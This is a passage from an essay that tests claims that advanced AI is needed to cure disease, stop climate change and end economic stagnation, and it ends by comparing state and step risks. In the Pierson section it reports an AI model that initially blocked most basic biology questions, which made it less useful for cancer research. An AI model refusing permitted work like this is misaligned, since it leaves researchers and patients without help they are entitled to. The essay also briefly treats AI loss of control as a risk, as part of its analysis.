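Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but that could have been due to chance. The trial did not measure deaths, and some of the extra cancers might never have become dangerous. Earlier detection can still matter a great deal, because five-year survival is nearly 100% for breast cancer that has not spread and about a third once it has reached distant organs.

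Older measures, developed without advanced AI, could also save many people. In the United States, about a quarter of adults were behind on recommended screening for breast, cervical or bowel cancer in 2021. Existing drugs cure about 95% of hepatitis C patients who take them, yet two-thirds of patients do not get proper treatment. The World Health Organization attributes more than seven million deaths a year to tobacco, or about 19,000 a day. Vaccines against 14 diseases have saved 154 million lives over 50 years, or more than 8,000 a day.

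Huffington goes further, citing an estimate that how people live, more than their genes, accounts for 80% of chronic disease and early death. She concludes that AI cannot cure all disease if human nature is ignored. But a drug can treat a disease whatever its cause, as statins and the new obesity drugs do. Public health campaigns have for decades urged people to exercise and stop smoking, with only partial success. As with any substitute, critics should count only the lives that such measures would actually save.

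For many deaths in childhood and middle age, then, the premise that advanced AI is necessary is false, or at least greatly exaggerated. It is much more plausible for ageing. Vaccination and screening help more people to reach 90, but they don't stop those people from dying soon afterwards. Ordinary research might eventually find a way to slow ageing, but probably too late for most people now alive. The medical argument for superintelligence is therefore stronger for ageing, which is the case Bostrom makes, than for the diseases that feature in company advertising.

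### Pierson's argument for waiting

In her June 2026 essay for *The Atlantic*, "I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast", Emma Pierson hopes that superhuman AI will be delayed, even though she would benefit from a cancer cure more than most people. Pierson, an AI professor at Berkeley whom Amodei once mentored, is 35 and carries a mutation that gives her a one-in-four risk of breast cancer by age 40. Her mother had the disease at 45, and surgeons recently removed Pierson's ovaries to protect her from another cancer.

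She gives two main reasons. She doubts AI will cure cancer soon, because the data come from experiments and trials that cannot run at the speed of a computer, and because scientists aren't yet making full use of the AI they have. She also thinks companies are moving too quickly to ensure AI's wider effects are good. Her example is Anthropic's Fable 5. Anthropic feared people might use the model to develop biological weapons, so it initially blocked answers to most basic biology questions, which made the model less useful for cancer research than its weaker predecessors. If developers can't make a powerful model safe, patients may not get its benefits, so some of the time spent on safety also helps medicine.

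Teslo (2026) doubts that even a cure would settle the matter. In *Curing cancer won't redeem AI*, she argues that people fear losing their purpose and their control over their lives, and that a promise of health does not address these fears. In an Anthropic survey of nearly 52,000 Americans, 64% said they were worried about AI taking jobs.

The invisible graveyard argument is a serious challenge to Pierson. She can accept a longer wait for herself, but not on behalf of someone who already has an incurable tumour. Slow trials don't change this, because if a cure depends on an AI system that arrives a year late, and the cure then takes eight years to test, patients still get it a year late. At current rates, nearly ten million people die of cancer in a year.

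Delaying advanced AI would do much less harm if testing is what holds up cures. *AI in Medicine* (2026), from Harvard Law School's Petrie-Flom Center, predicts that testing will be the bottleneck once AI can find promising molecules in a fraction of the usual time. Good candidates would then be waiting for clinical trials, and a more capable model would mainly lengthen the queue. Nobody has shown that this queue already exists for most diseases. Where it does, a year spent running more trials would help patients more than a year spent building a more powerful model, and the trials would also produce the human data that later models need.

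## The claim that advanced AI is needed to stop climate change

Many remedies for climate change, such as solar panels, wind turbines and electric cars, already work and are on sale. The case for needing advanced AI therefore depends on the claim that either people won't adopt these remedies fast enough or the remedies will be insufficient even if they do.

### Eric Schmidt's bet

Schmidt made the first claim in October 2024, when he said that the world would miss its climate goals anyway and that he would rather bet on AI than constrain it. In remarks quoted by TechSpot, he predicted that AI's enormous energy needs would swamp other efforts and said that "we're not going to get there through conservation". He had already warned, in CNBC's *Ex-Google CEO Eric Schmidt on the world's biggest problem* (2022), that "we really will be toast" if people fail to address climate change.

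His argument is strongest as a comparison of two gambles. Governments have negotiated over the climate for more than 30 years, and emissions are still at record levels, while AI is rapidly making discoveries. Restricting AI to save electricity would bring a small, certain benefit but might lose a very large one.

Schmidt has a financial interest in the outcome. Marcus, in *Eric Schmidt's Risky Bet on AI and Climate Change*, pointed to Schmidt's large stake in AI companies. Schmidt has since co-founded Bolt, which will supply power to data centres in West Texas. It will start with natural gas, then add renewables, and hopes to develop nuclear power eventually, according to Fortune (2026).

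Other technology executives share his pessimism. Joshi names several people who have called climate goals essentially unachievable, including the head of the data-centre developer Crusoe and a former head of Ireland's grid operator, and labels the habit "tactical fatalism". Optimists are at least as common. The economist Nicholas Stern (2024) wrote in *Green and intelligent*, a guest post on Google's website, that AI could give the world "a chance to stay within 1.5℃". Like Altman's hope of "fixing the climate", this is a claim about AI's benefits.

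### The baseline: severe harm or the end of civilisation

Each year, the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) compares governments' plans with the emissions cuts their climate goals require. Its October 2026 report projects warming of 2.8°C above pre-industrial levels by 2100 under current policies, and 2.6°C if countries deliver their latest pledges in full, according to Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026). In the Paris Agreement, governments promised to keep warming well below 2°C and aim for 1.5°C.

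Schmidt was right about the stricter goal. According to UNEP's summary, reproduced in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), the world can no longer limit its overshoot of 1.5°C to a tenth of a degree. The best remaining pathway would probably limit peak warming to 1.7–1.8°C and has about an even chance of bringing it back to 1.5°C by 2100. That pathway requires emissions to fall 45% between 2025 and 2035. The new pledges, from about two-thirds of countries, would cut them by 11–15%.

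His explanation, that the world is "not organized" to act, is too bleak. Solar and wind power have grown faster than the most optimistic forecasts since governments adopted the Paris Agreement, and UNEP finds evidence that climate policies reduce emissions. Growth in global emissions has slowed from 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2016 to 0.8% a year over the past decade. In UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025), projected warming under current policies fell from 3.1°C to 2.8°C in one year, though the projection has not improved since.

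Schmidt's inference also has a gap, because further emissions do damage even if the world is certain to miss a target. Five years of emissions at the current level add about 200 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide to the atmosphere and raise peak warming by around 0.1°C. Governments that have failed to hold warming to 1.5°C have as much reason as before to prevent the next tenth of a degree.

Whether the baseline is a catastrophe depends on what the word means. UNEP warns of irreversible changes to ice sheets, ocean circulation, permafrost and coral, and of devastating effects on people. According to *Climate 'Overshoot' Is Coming* (Berwyn, 2026), a separate UN report concluded that "there are no good outcomes" if warming stays above 1.5°C. These forecasts describe severe and lasting harm, which could mean ruin for some low-lying or very hot places, but not the end of civilisation.

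Researchers have studied the worst cases much less. *Climate Endgame* (Kemp et al., 2022) criticises this neglect and argues that climate change could contribute to the collapse of societies through famine, conflict and other knock-on effects. Warming could also exceed the central projection if the climate proves more sensitive than expected. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from climate change over the next century at about one in 1,000, compared with one in ten for AI. These numbers are personal judgements, but anyone who invokes climate change as a threat to humanity's survival needs to justify a much higher figure than his.

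### What existing AI could cut

In 2025, the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, estimated how much existing AI applications could reduce carbon dioxide emissions. The main estimate in its *AI and climate change* is 1.4 billion tonnes in 2035, or around 5% of energy-related emissions, assuming that industry, transport and buildings widely adopt these applications. The savings come from many small improvements. For example, better heating and cooling controls can save around 10% of a building's energy, and better routes and driving can make vehicles 5–10% more efficient.

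The estimate leaves out any breakthrough that AI might produce, so it doesn't test Schmidt's larger hope. It also depends on widespread adoption. The agency sees "no momentum" that would ensure this, and warns that the effect could be marginal without it. Companies may lack data or skilled staff, and regulations may hinder adoption. Rebound effects could also cancel some of the savings, for example if cheap driverless cars draw passengers away from trains and buses.

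Stern, Romani and colleagues (2025) reach a higher figure in *Green and intelligent*, a journal article that shares its title with Stern's guest post. They examined electricity, meat and dairy, and light road vehicles, which together produce nearly half of global emissions. New technologies tend to spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then rapidly, then slowly again as the market fills. The researchers based such curves on the history of similar technologies, then estimated how much AI could speed up adoption by making low-carbon products cheaper, more attractive or easier to obtain. They also counted efficiency gains, such as more passengers per electric car.

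In their model, AI helps grids absorb more solar and wind power by forecasting supply and demand, food companies find proteins that make meat substitutes taste better, and chemists find cheaper battery materials. The total reduction in emissions is 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes a year by 2035, according to the LSE, the London university where Stern works. The result depends on people's choices as well as on AI. Better-tasting proteins reduce emissions only if people buy them, and shared cars make little difference unless drivers give up their own.

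The study leaves out rebound effects and anything AI does for polluting industries, such as helping oil companies find and extract more oil. Both omissions make the net benefit look larger. On the other hand, it covers only three sectors and does not account for the chance that progress in one might spread to others.

Even the higher estimate falls well short of what the climate goals require. Global greenhouse gas emissions were equivalent to 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025, so a 45% cut by 2035 would be about 26 billion tonnes. The IEA's saving would supply roughly a twentieth of that cut, and Stern's between an eighth and a fifth. Holding peak warming to 1.9°C would take a cut of about 14 billion tonnes, and the IEA's saving would supply a tenth of it. These comparisons are rough because both studies measure savings against projected emissions, while UNEP measures cuts from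 the 2025 level. IEA analysts write in the Italian publication RiEnergia that it is an overstatement to expect AI alone to solve the emissions problem.

### Where Google's 5 to 10% came from

For several years Google cited a more ambitious figure, claiming that scaling up proven AI applications could cut global emissions by 5 to 10% by 2030, as much as the European Union emits. In December 2023 Google's chief sustainability officer and the global chair of Boston Consulting Group (BCG) wrote in *Fortune* that enabling AI "may prove one of the most impactful climate actions we can take today" (Brandt and Lesser, 2023).

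Joshi traced the 5 to 10% figure through its references to a 2021 BCG blog post. BCG's consultants had extrapolated it from their experience with clients. Google was still using the figure in April 2025, in a policy document aimed at the European Union.

A consultant's experience can be a reasonable source for a hypothesis, but clients who hire consultants to cut emissions are unlikely to be typical, and a saving in one factory may not carry over to farms or forests. The figure is also very large for so short a time. UNEP expects the new national pledges to cut emissions by 5–8% by 2030 if governments carry them out in full. Google was in effect claiming that AI could cut emissions by as much as the combined pledges of most of the world's governments.

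Stern and colleagues criticise this estimate and a similar one by Microsoft and the accounting firm PwC because companies selling AI produced them without peer review and without disclosing all their methods.

| Estimate | Yearly saving | Year | Basis | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google and BCG | 2.6–5.3 billion tonnes | 2030 | Consultants' experience with clients | Clients may not be typical |
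| Microsoft and PwC | 1–2.5 billion tonnes | 2030 | A model of the whole economy | Methods only partly disclosed |
| IEA | 1.4 billion tonnes | 2035 | Existing applications in industry, transport and buildings | Assumes widespread adoption |
| Stern and colleagues | 3.2–5.4 billion tonnes | 2035 | Adoption curves for three sectors | Leaves out rebound effects |

All four estimates concern specific uses of AI such as forecasting, control and design. None of them measures what a transformative system would do.

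### Joshi's audit

In a February 2026 audit, Joshi tested the written claims behind such estimates. He sorted 154 claims by type of AI and checked what evidence each one cited. When a claim had several references, he recorded the strongest.

Only 26% of the claims cited published academic papers, while 36% cited nothing at all. Another 29% relied on corporate publications, and 8% on news media, campaign groups, other institutions or unpublished papers. Even the IEA's report, which cited many academic studies, had some poor sources. Its source for the statement that AI tools can avoid up to half of wasted building material was the website of a company that sells cost estimates to builders. Its source for a cruise line's 5% fuel saving was a maritime website that names no human authors.

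Joshi found no case in which a consumer tool such as ChatGPT had led to a verifiable and substantial cut in emissions. The four claims about such tools all came from a 2023 Microsoft document. One was that an AI assistant helps programmers write code up to 55% faster, which does not show that emissions fell.

The campaign group Beyond Fossil Fuels published the audit, which climate groups paid for. The limits of its method matter more than its funding. Joshi counted claims, so a trivial saving has the same weight as a huge one. Four of his eight sources came from Microsoft and two were chapters of the same IEA report, so his sample is also narrower than the number suggests. A claim without a reference may still be true, and a search of eight documents cannot establish that no general-purpose system has cut emissions anywhere.

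He counted generative systems with a narrow purpose, such as a chatbot trained only on climate reports, as traditional AI. That is sensible for a study of energy use, because such systems are small, but it means that the 150 "traditional" claims include some technology closely related to today's general models.

Joshi did not examine the mathematical models that produce totals in the billions of tonnes. He reasonably argues that weak case studies cast doubt on models built from them. But he also concludes that a net climate benefit from AI in general is "utterly implausible", which is too strong a conclusion to draw from an audit of footnotes. The audit does show that companies were making large promises on weak evidence.

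### AI's own emissions

Data centres used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, and their consumption had grown four times as fast as total electricity use since 2017. The IEA attributed around 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year to that electricity, or 0.5% of emissions from burning fuel. AI was responsible for only part of those emissions, and the researcher Alex de Vries-Gao estimated its 2025 emissions at 33 to 80 million tonnes.

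Those figures are rising quickly. According to RiEnergia, the IEA projects 500 million tonnes in 2035 if AI grows rapidly. A later IEA report found that AI's energy use was growing faster than the deployment of AI for climate purposes, according to Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*.

If data centres did emit 500 million tonnes, the IEA's potential saving of 1.4 billion would still be almost three times as large, and achieving a little over a third of it would be enough to reduce emissions overall. This comparison, which technology companies like, combines two largely separate kinds of AI. David Rolnick, who co-founded the non-profit Climate Change AI, objects that the systems useful for the climate are mostly not the ones that use a lot of energy. In projections for 2030 by the equipment maker Schneider Electric, which Joshi cites,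 generative AI uses six to fourteen times as much electricity as traditional AI. Improving a grid operator's wind forecasts, for example, doesn't require training a larger chatbot.

Critics, in turn, sometimes overstate AI's harm to the climate. Even 500 million tonnes would be less than 1% of today's global greenhouse gas emissions. Data centres can do more damage locally, and some American utilities have kept coal plants open to supply them. But limiting AI's electricity use would not come close to meeting the world's climate goals.

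This supports Schmidt's argument. Suppose that leaving AI unconstrained adds half a billion tonnes of emissions a year and brings a 10% chance of an invention that cuts ten billion. The expected cut is a billion tonnes a year, twice the added emissions. The 10% is made up for illustration, but the expected cut would exceed the added emissions at any chance above 5%.

Schmidt, however, weighed AI's electricity use against the hope of a solution to climate change, and did not address loss of control. Someone who wants to slow frontier AI because it might escape human control can accept his whole argument about energy and still refuse to build it.

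### Invention or deployment

Much of this decade's climate work is deploying technology that already exists. Stern and colleagues note that Africa has about 60% of the world's best solar resources, yet it received less than 2% of the money invested in clean energy in 2023. Investors regard many African projects as risky and want high returns. AI might help by giving lenders better information about those risks. The IEA also estimates that wider use of current AI applications could free up 175 gigawatts of transmission capacity in existing grids. Both uses would help, and neither requires transformative AI.

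New inventions would arrive too late for many of the cuts that UNEP wants by 2035. Energy technologies often take decades to go from first research to commercial use. AI may shorten the research considerably, but companies still have to build pilot plants, find customers and construct factories.

The best reply in favor of advanced AI concerns the years after 2035. Stern and colleagues cite an IEA estimate that almost half the cuts needed for net zero by 2050 will come from technologies that are still prototypes or demonstrations. The pathway back to 1.5°C also requires removing about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air this century, more than five times the world's yearly greenhouse gas emissions. UNEP doubts this is achievable, for both technological and economic reasons. A lack of invention is therefore part of the problem here, and existing remedies may well not be enough.

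AI has shown promise in finding new materials. A narrow Google DeepMind system called GNoME identified more than two million theoretical crystal structures, over 45 times as many as scientists had previously found, and some might lead to better batteries or solar cells. But before a predicted crystal can be used, someone has to make it, test it and find a way to produce it cheaply by the tonne. General AI systems now solve mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for generations, so they might also improve on GNoME.

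Schmidt's defenders can also say that invention can make deployment easier. Governments that won't pay for expensive clean power may adopt it eagerly once it costs less than coal. If AI made fusion cheap, power companies would need much less persuasion to build fusion plants, though they would still need sites, licences and grid connections. A sufficiently advanced AI might also help with construction by designing factories and running the robots that build them.

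Carbon removal is harder because it has few natural buyers. A fusion plant sells electricity, whereas a plant that removes carbon dioxide from the air mostly benefits everyone else. At $100 a tonne, removing 320 billion tonnes would cost $32 trillion. If AI halved the price, governments would still have to find $16 trillion. If countries can't organise themselves well enough to cut emissions, they may not be able to organise the funding for removal either.

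Relying on future removal also increases the amount of carbon dioxide that must be removed. Ten more years of emissions at today's level would add about 400 billion tonnes, more than the total removal UNEP's pathway already requires. The hope of a breakthrough is therefore a good reason to fund research, but not to postpone cuts.

### How far the argument supports transformative AI

The premise that only transformative AI would be enough is false for the coming decade, because existing technology could make most of the necessary emissions cuts and narrow AI could help. Governments may be unlikely to act in time for political reasons, but transformative AI would not remove that difficulty unless its inventions were so cheap that they spread without much public support.

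The premise is more plausible for carbon removal later in the century, though still unproven. Narrow AI systems may find the necessary materials, and ordinary research has another 25 years or so before removal must reach its full scale. The first industrial revolution ran largely on coal, and a second could need far more energy, so it is also unclear whether transformative AI would reduce emissions overall.

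The risk from AI itself weakens the argument further. If the feared catastrophe is the end of humanity and Ord's estimate of one in 1,000 for climate change is about right, climate change can't justify an AI risk above 0.1%, however good a remedy AI would be. The limit is higher if catastrophe is defined more broadly. Suppose severe climate harm is certain, advanced AI would prevent 60% of it, the best alternative would prevent 40%, and an AI catastrophe would be ten times as bad. The acceptable AI risk is then about 2%, a fifth of the 10% at the bottom of Amodei's range.

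Waiting for safer AI would also harm the climate less than Schmidt's bet suggests. Even if transformative AI would end all emissions on the day it arrived, a five-year delay would add about 0.1°C to peak warming at the current rate. Delaying a system that only sped up the transition would add less warming.

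## The claim that economies will stagnate or decline without advanced AI

The economic version of the necessity argument starts from an existing slowdown in productivity growth. US labour productivity, the amount of output per hour of work, grew 2.3% a year from 1947 to 2007 and has averaged 1.6% since, according to ITIF (2025), a technology policy think tank. That change lengthens the time it takes output per hour to double from about 30 years to about 44. Because a slowdown is not a catastrophe, someone who argues that advanced AI is necessary also has to show that something much worse is coming and that nothing else would prevent it.

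### Thiel's stagnation thesis

Peter Thiel has argued since 2011 that progress outside computing slowed around 1970. He repeated the argument in an interview with the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat, quoted in New Savanna's *Ross Douthat interviews Peter Thiel, who is clueless* (2025). He said that ships, trains, cars and planes kept getting faster for two centuries, ending with Concorde and the Apollo missions, and that only "the world of bits" has kept up that pace since. In a 2026 interview with The Harvard Salient, a student magazine, he added that universities produce about 100 times as many PhDs as in the 1920s, so if science is moving no faster than it did then, the average scientist is 99% less productive.

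Thiel thinks a society that fails to resume its progress "unravels". He defines the middle class as people who expect their children to do better than they did, so it disappears when people lose that expectation. Governments that run deficits and students who borrow are also counting on future growth. When growth stops, people can get ahead only by taking from each other, and inheritance matters more because there is so little new wealth.

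Peter Thiel told Ross Douthat that without AI, "there's just nothing going on". Yet he doesn't expect AI to transform society totally. He guesses its effect will be roughly on the scale of the internet in the late 1990s, which he thinks added perhaps one percentage point a year to growth for 10 to 15 years. He isn't sure that would end the stagnation. He would also like trips to Mars and cures for dementia, but he says he will take AI if it is all we have.

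Thiel presents AI as the best bet available but does not promise that it will work. His guess of an extra percentage point a year is less gloomy than it sounds, because while it lasted it would more than make up for the 0.7 points that American productivity growth has lost since 2007. He also does not dismiss the dangers. In a 2024 conversation at the Hoover Institution, he said that the people urging caution about AI were winning the argument in Silicon Valley.

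### Public debt and ageing

Elon Musk, whose companies build both AI and robots, makes a more urgent claim. He told Patel in February 2026 that without AI and robots the United States was "1000% going to go bankrupt" and that nothing else would solve the national debt. *Musk tells Isaacson only AI and robots can fix US debt* (Stan, 2026) reports that in October he told his biographer, Walter Isaacson, that the country could not save its way out. By December he had raised the requirement. *Elon Musk Claims Only 'Superintelligence Robots' Can Prevent 'Total Societal Collapse'* (Welch, 2026) reports him saying that only "superintelligence robots" could now prevent bankruptcy and "total societal collapse".

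The debt is a serious problem. Interest on it came to $1.22 trillion in the 2025 fiscal year, according to Fortune (2025). But faster growth, a smaller deficit, or a mix of the two could stop it from rising relative to GDP. Suppose a government owes a year's GDP, pays an interest rate equal to its economy's growth rate, and runs a deficit of 3% of GDP before interest. Its debt then rises by about three percentage points of GDP a year. Three extra points of growth would stop the rise. So would tax increases or spending cuts worth 3% of GDP, or one extra point of growth combined with increases or cuts worth 2%.

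Musk rules out the other routes on political grounds. He led a drive to cut federal spending in 2025 and concluded that almost nobody in power wants to cut anything. He also told Isaacson that cuts could happen if President Trump made them his main goal, so his claim is a prediction about what politicians will choose to do. The same pessimism should apply to his own remedy, because politicians who refuse to cut spending or raise taxes might well spend the revenue from an AI boom too.

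"Bankruptcy" is also an imprecise term for the danger. The United States borrows in its own currency, so its government can always create dollars to repay lenders. A debt crisis would more likely bring inflation, higher interest rates and abrupt cuts to public services. These would hurt many people badly but would not amount to the collapse of society.

Ageing makes the budget harder to balance because fewer workers support each pensioner. Suppose a country goes from three workers per pensioner to two over 30 years. Workers then make up 67% of workers and pensioners combined, down from 75%, which on its own would cut average income by 11%. If output per worker grows 1.6% a year, average income still ends up 43% higher, although workers would have to pay a larger share of their earnings towards pensions and care, and many would resent it.

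### Why growth could slow further

That calculation assumes that productivity will keep growing at its recent pace, but economists have a reason to doubt that it will. In many of their models, long-run growth comes from new ideas, and the growth rate equals the number of researchers multiplied by research productivity, or how much improvement each researcher produces.

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues examined a range of industries, products and firms and found that research effort was rising while research productivity fell sharply. Their best-known example is Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a computer chip. Each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) puts the resulting fall in research productivity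 at about 6.8% a year, which halves it about every ten years. Nintil notes that a later study used the same method outside the United States and found the same pattern.

Chips kept improving at the same pace over this period because the industry hired more people, but it is unclear how long a whole economy can do that. Suppose 1,000 researchers improve a product by 2% a year, and their productivity falls by 5% a year. After 20 years, each researcher achieves 36% as much as at the start, and the same team improves the product by only 0.7% a year. Restoring the 2% rate would take about 2,800 researchers. If the team had instead shrunk by 1% a year, to 818 people, the product would improve by 0.6% a year, and AI would have to make each researcher about 3.4 times as productive to restore the original rate.

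American growth has depended heavily on increases of this kind. For Our Posterity's *My Favorite Chad Jones Papers* cites an estimate by the economist Charles Jones, one of Bloom's co-authors, that about 1.7 percentage points of the 2% annual growth since the 1950s came from temporary sources. For example, the share of people who went to university and the share of workers in research both rose, but neither can rise forever.

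*The End of Economic Growth?* (Jones, 2022) examines what happens if the population also shrinks. Women in rich countries and in China already have fewer than two children on average, too few to replace the parents. In Jones's model, everybody has some chance of producing ideas, so a shrinking population produces fewer and fewer ideas. Living standards stop rising and the number of people falls towards zero, an outcome he calls the "Empty Planet". If income per person initially grows 1% a year and the population falls 1% a year, incomes eventually level off 60–90% above today's. In a more optimistic version, where ideas do not get harder to find, they level off 170% above today's.

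| | Today | After 50 years | After 100 years | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 100 | 61 | 37 | Close to 0 |
| Income per person | 100 | 130 | 143 | 159 |
| Total output | 100 | 79 | 52 | Close to 0 |
| Yearly growth in income per person | 1% | 0.28% | 0.13% | 0% |

*Worked out from Jones's formula, using the values that give the lowest incomes in his range.*

In this model, the average person never becomes poorer than today, but total output falls by almost half in a century. A country's debt does not shrink when its population does, so Musk's fear about debt applies more strongly to a country that is losing people than to one that is only growing slowly.

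Jones says his results are "not a forecast". AI might generate enough ideas to keep incomes rising, or groups with large families might come to make up most of the population. But if people gradually lost knowledge as their numbers fell, living standards would decline.

### Slow growth, decline and collapse

The US economy has grown slowly since 2007, but Americans have still become richer. In a decline, people would become poorer. In a collapse, governments and food supplies would fail and large numbers of people would die. The evidence for slow growth is good. Jones's model yields a decline only with the extra assumption about lost knowledge, and it does not yield a collapse.

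Thiel argues that slow growth leads to collapse through politics. He points out that inequality in the United States rose much more during the slowdown than in the fast-growing decades after 1945, but this is a correlation, and many other things changed over the same period. His interviewers at The Harvard Salient reminded him that the economist Joseph Schumpeter expected the opposite, that rapid innovation would turn the people it displaced against capitalism. Transformative AI could displace many people, so it might cause the revolt that Thiel hopes it will prevent.

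Japan is a useful test because its economy has grown slowly since the early 1990s and its deaths outnumber its births, yet it remains a rich and orderly democracy. A defender of Thiel could fairly reply that Japan has been able to import ideas from, and sell goods to, a world that was still growing. No modern country has lived through worldwide stagnation.

Thiel also cites the decline of Rome. *Flying Cars, AI, and Peter Thiel's Myth of Stagnation*, a 2025 reply to the Douthat interview, blames Rome's fall on exhausted finances, epidemics and political fragmentation rather than a lack of inventions. Exhausted finances are close to what Musk fears, so the example only partly helps Thiel's critics.

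The philosopher William MacAskill makes a longer-term argument in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). If progress stalled for many centuries at a stage when people knew how to engineer deadly pathogens but had no reliable defence against them, even a 0.1% annual risk of catastrophe would add up to 63% over 1,000 years. MacAskill compares humanity to a climber on a cliff without ropes, who is safe only at the top and will eventually tire and fall by staying still.

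One reply is that research produces the pathogens as well as the defences. A civilisation that stopped inventing would create no new weapons, and it could still stockpile vaccines and improve building ventilation. MacAskill can answer that existing weapons would remain, and that nobody knows whether existing defences would be enough for 1,000 years. Whether faster growth would shorten the dangerous period depends on those other dangers.

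Timing is a greater difficulty for anyone who uses MacAskill's argument to justify building AI quickly. Under the assumptions behind Jones's 60–90% range, knowledge takes roughly 50 to 75 years to get halfway to its ceiling once the population starts falling 1% a year, and the world's population is still growing. If a permanent stall is that far off, the argument is a reason to make sure that growth continues over the coming centuries, but it gives little reason to hurry AI development this decade.

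### What AI has done for growth so far

Jason Furman, who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, used a Federal Reserve model in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) to estimate how much building data centres has raised American GDP. He found an increase of only about 0.3%, because companies import most of the equipment. Including the accompanying stock market boom brings the figure to 0.6%. Private investment in everything else has fallen slightly as a share of GDP.

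These numbers measure the effect of spending on AI. Stagnation concerns how much an economy can produce with the workers it has, so the numbers are weak evidence about whether AI can end it. Furman sees some early signs of higher productivity, but calls them "debatable and not large".

Federal Reserve researchers Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that AI's effect on overall productivity appears small so far. American productivity growth has picked up in recent years, but mostly for reasons that predate generative AI, and most firms still use AI lightly or not at all. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, found no "AI miracle" in the figures for 2024 and 2025 and says that 2026 looks worse. His comments appear in 冯 (2026), *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* ("Has AI really raised productivity?"), an article for the Chinese news outlet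 Yicai.

A Stanford AI scholar disagrees, arguing that productivity growth doubled in 2025 because businesses had started to benefit from their earlier investment (Ma, 2026, *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*). His argument relies on a J-curve, in which a new technology lowers measured productivity while firms retrain staff and reorganise, then raises it. Large costs did come early, with the big AI companies committing about $300 billion to investment in 2025, according to the New York Fed blog Liberty Street Economics (2026). But a single good year cannot show that AI was responsible, especially when so few firms were using it heavily.

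Sceptics should be careful too. In 1998 the economist Paul Krugman predicted that the internet would affect the economy no more than the fax machine had. Smith (2026), in *What the AI boom is doing for Americans*, points out that an information technology boom was already raising American productivity at the time and interrupted the long stagnation for some years.

National statistics also lag behind what AI can now do. Carollo and colleagues cite AI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns fluid flow, as a sign that AI is speeding up research. In mathematics, at least, AI has reversed the fall in research productivity that Bloom and colleagues measured in other fields.

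Doing the same for batteries or drugs will be harder. If half the time in a research project goes on experiments that AI can't speed up, even instantaneous thinking would only double the project's speed. In a field where research productivity falls as fast as it has for chips, that doubling would make up for ten years of decline. To offset further decline, AI would have to keep getting better or take over the laboratory work as well.

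The case for more advanced AI is most convincing here. Jones's bleak result depends on the link between population and ideas. Machines that could do everything a researcher does, including the experiments, would break that link, because the number of researchers would then depend on how many machines people built. Musk told Patel that AI and robots would bring double-digit economic growth within years. Furman told Yicai that he expects productivity growth to rise from 1.5% to about 2.5% a year, not to the 10% that some people in Silicon Valley imagine. Output per hour would double in 28 years at 2.5% growth and in about seven at 10%.

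### Other ways to keep economies growing

How badly economies need AI depends partly on why progress slowed. If researchers have made the easy discoveries, as Bloom and colleagues' results suggest, a large increase in research effort is an obvious remedy, and AI could provide it. If institutions became timid and bureaucratic, governments can reform them. Thiel leans towards the second explanation, which weakens his claim that AI is all we have. He told Douthat that a conventional machine intelligence might not help much, since there have always been plenty of clever people and "things have been stuck for other reasons".

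He has several reforms in mind. He complains that building a nuclear reactor takes 15 years when it could take two, and that only about 2% of National Institutes of Health grants go to scientists under 40. He admires how DARPA, the US defence research agency, worked in the 1950s and 1960s, when one official who knew 20 excellent people could simply give them money. His proposal to stop requiring double-blind drug trials is much less attractive, because doctors would find it harder to tell which drugs work. Reform is slow and meets resistance, but many uses of AI would face the same problems. An AI-designed reactor, for example, would need a licence like any other.

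Governments could also pay for more research. Thiel objects that funding has already grown enormously with little result. Bloom and colleagues' findings partly support him, because they imply that spending must keep rising just to hold growth steady. But they also imply that growth would have been lower without the past increases.

Some of the extra researchers could be people the present system overlooks. For Our Posterity quotes Jones on the talent the world has missed because China and India were poor and because women faced barriers to becoming inventors. Better schools and fairer hiring would help, as would migration, which moves talented people to places with good laboratories. According to Thiel's interviewers, around 40% of scientists with doctorates in the United States are foreign-born. Migrants of working age also ease the strain of ageing and debt almost at once. But migration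 cannot offset a fall in world population, because it only moves people from one place to another.

Family policy deals with that problem more directly, and Jones thinks it may matter far more than economists have appreciated. In his model, a subsidy for having children can restore lasting growth if it comes early enough. If society waits until productivity growth has dropped to about 0.1% a year, even the best available policy no longer restores growth. Actual subsidies have had modest effects, however. South Korea has spent heavily on them, and its birth rate is still among the lowest in the world. Even if a subsidy did raise the birth rate, the additional children would not become researchers for more than 20 years.

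Wider use of existing AI could also raise growth. Furman estimates that only about 10% of firms have worked out how to get large gains from it, and he thinks the economy has so far used just a small part of what current models can do. If wider use added even 0.7 percentage points to annual productivity growth, American productivity would be growing at its postwar rate again. That rate might not last, because ideas would keep getting harder to find, but governments would gain time for slower remedies such as family policy. Superintelligence might raise growth much further, and Jones has separately modelled how much extinction risk such growth could justify, but avoiding stagnation requires far less growth.

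## The claim that advanced AI would protect humanity from other global dangers

Nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or a weapon not yet invented could devastate humanity in any given year. Bostrom hopes that an aligned superintelligence, one that pursues the goals people intended, would greatly reduce these dangers by helping governments avoid war, countering new bioweapons and advising leaders on the likely consequences of major decisions. On this view, delaying superintelligence leaves humanity exposed to these dangers for longer. But building it is also dangerous, so the argument depends on how that risk compares with the risk of waiting.

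### Risks that accumulate and risks run once

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguishes state risks from step risks, which helps with this comparison. As EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* explains, a state risk comes from being in a certain situation and grows with the time spent there. For example, an asteroid is more likely to hit Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A step risk comes from moving into a new situation and doesn't generally depend on how long the move takes. Nuclear war is largely a state risk, because the danger lasts as long as the weapons do. Loss of control over a new superintelligence is closer to a step risk.

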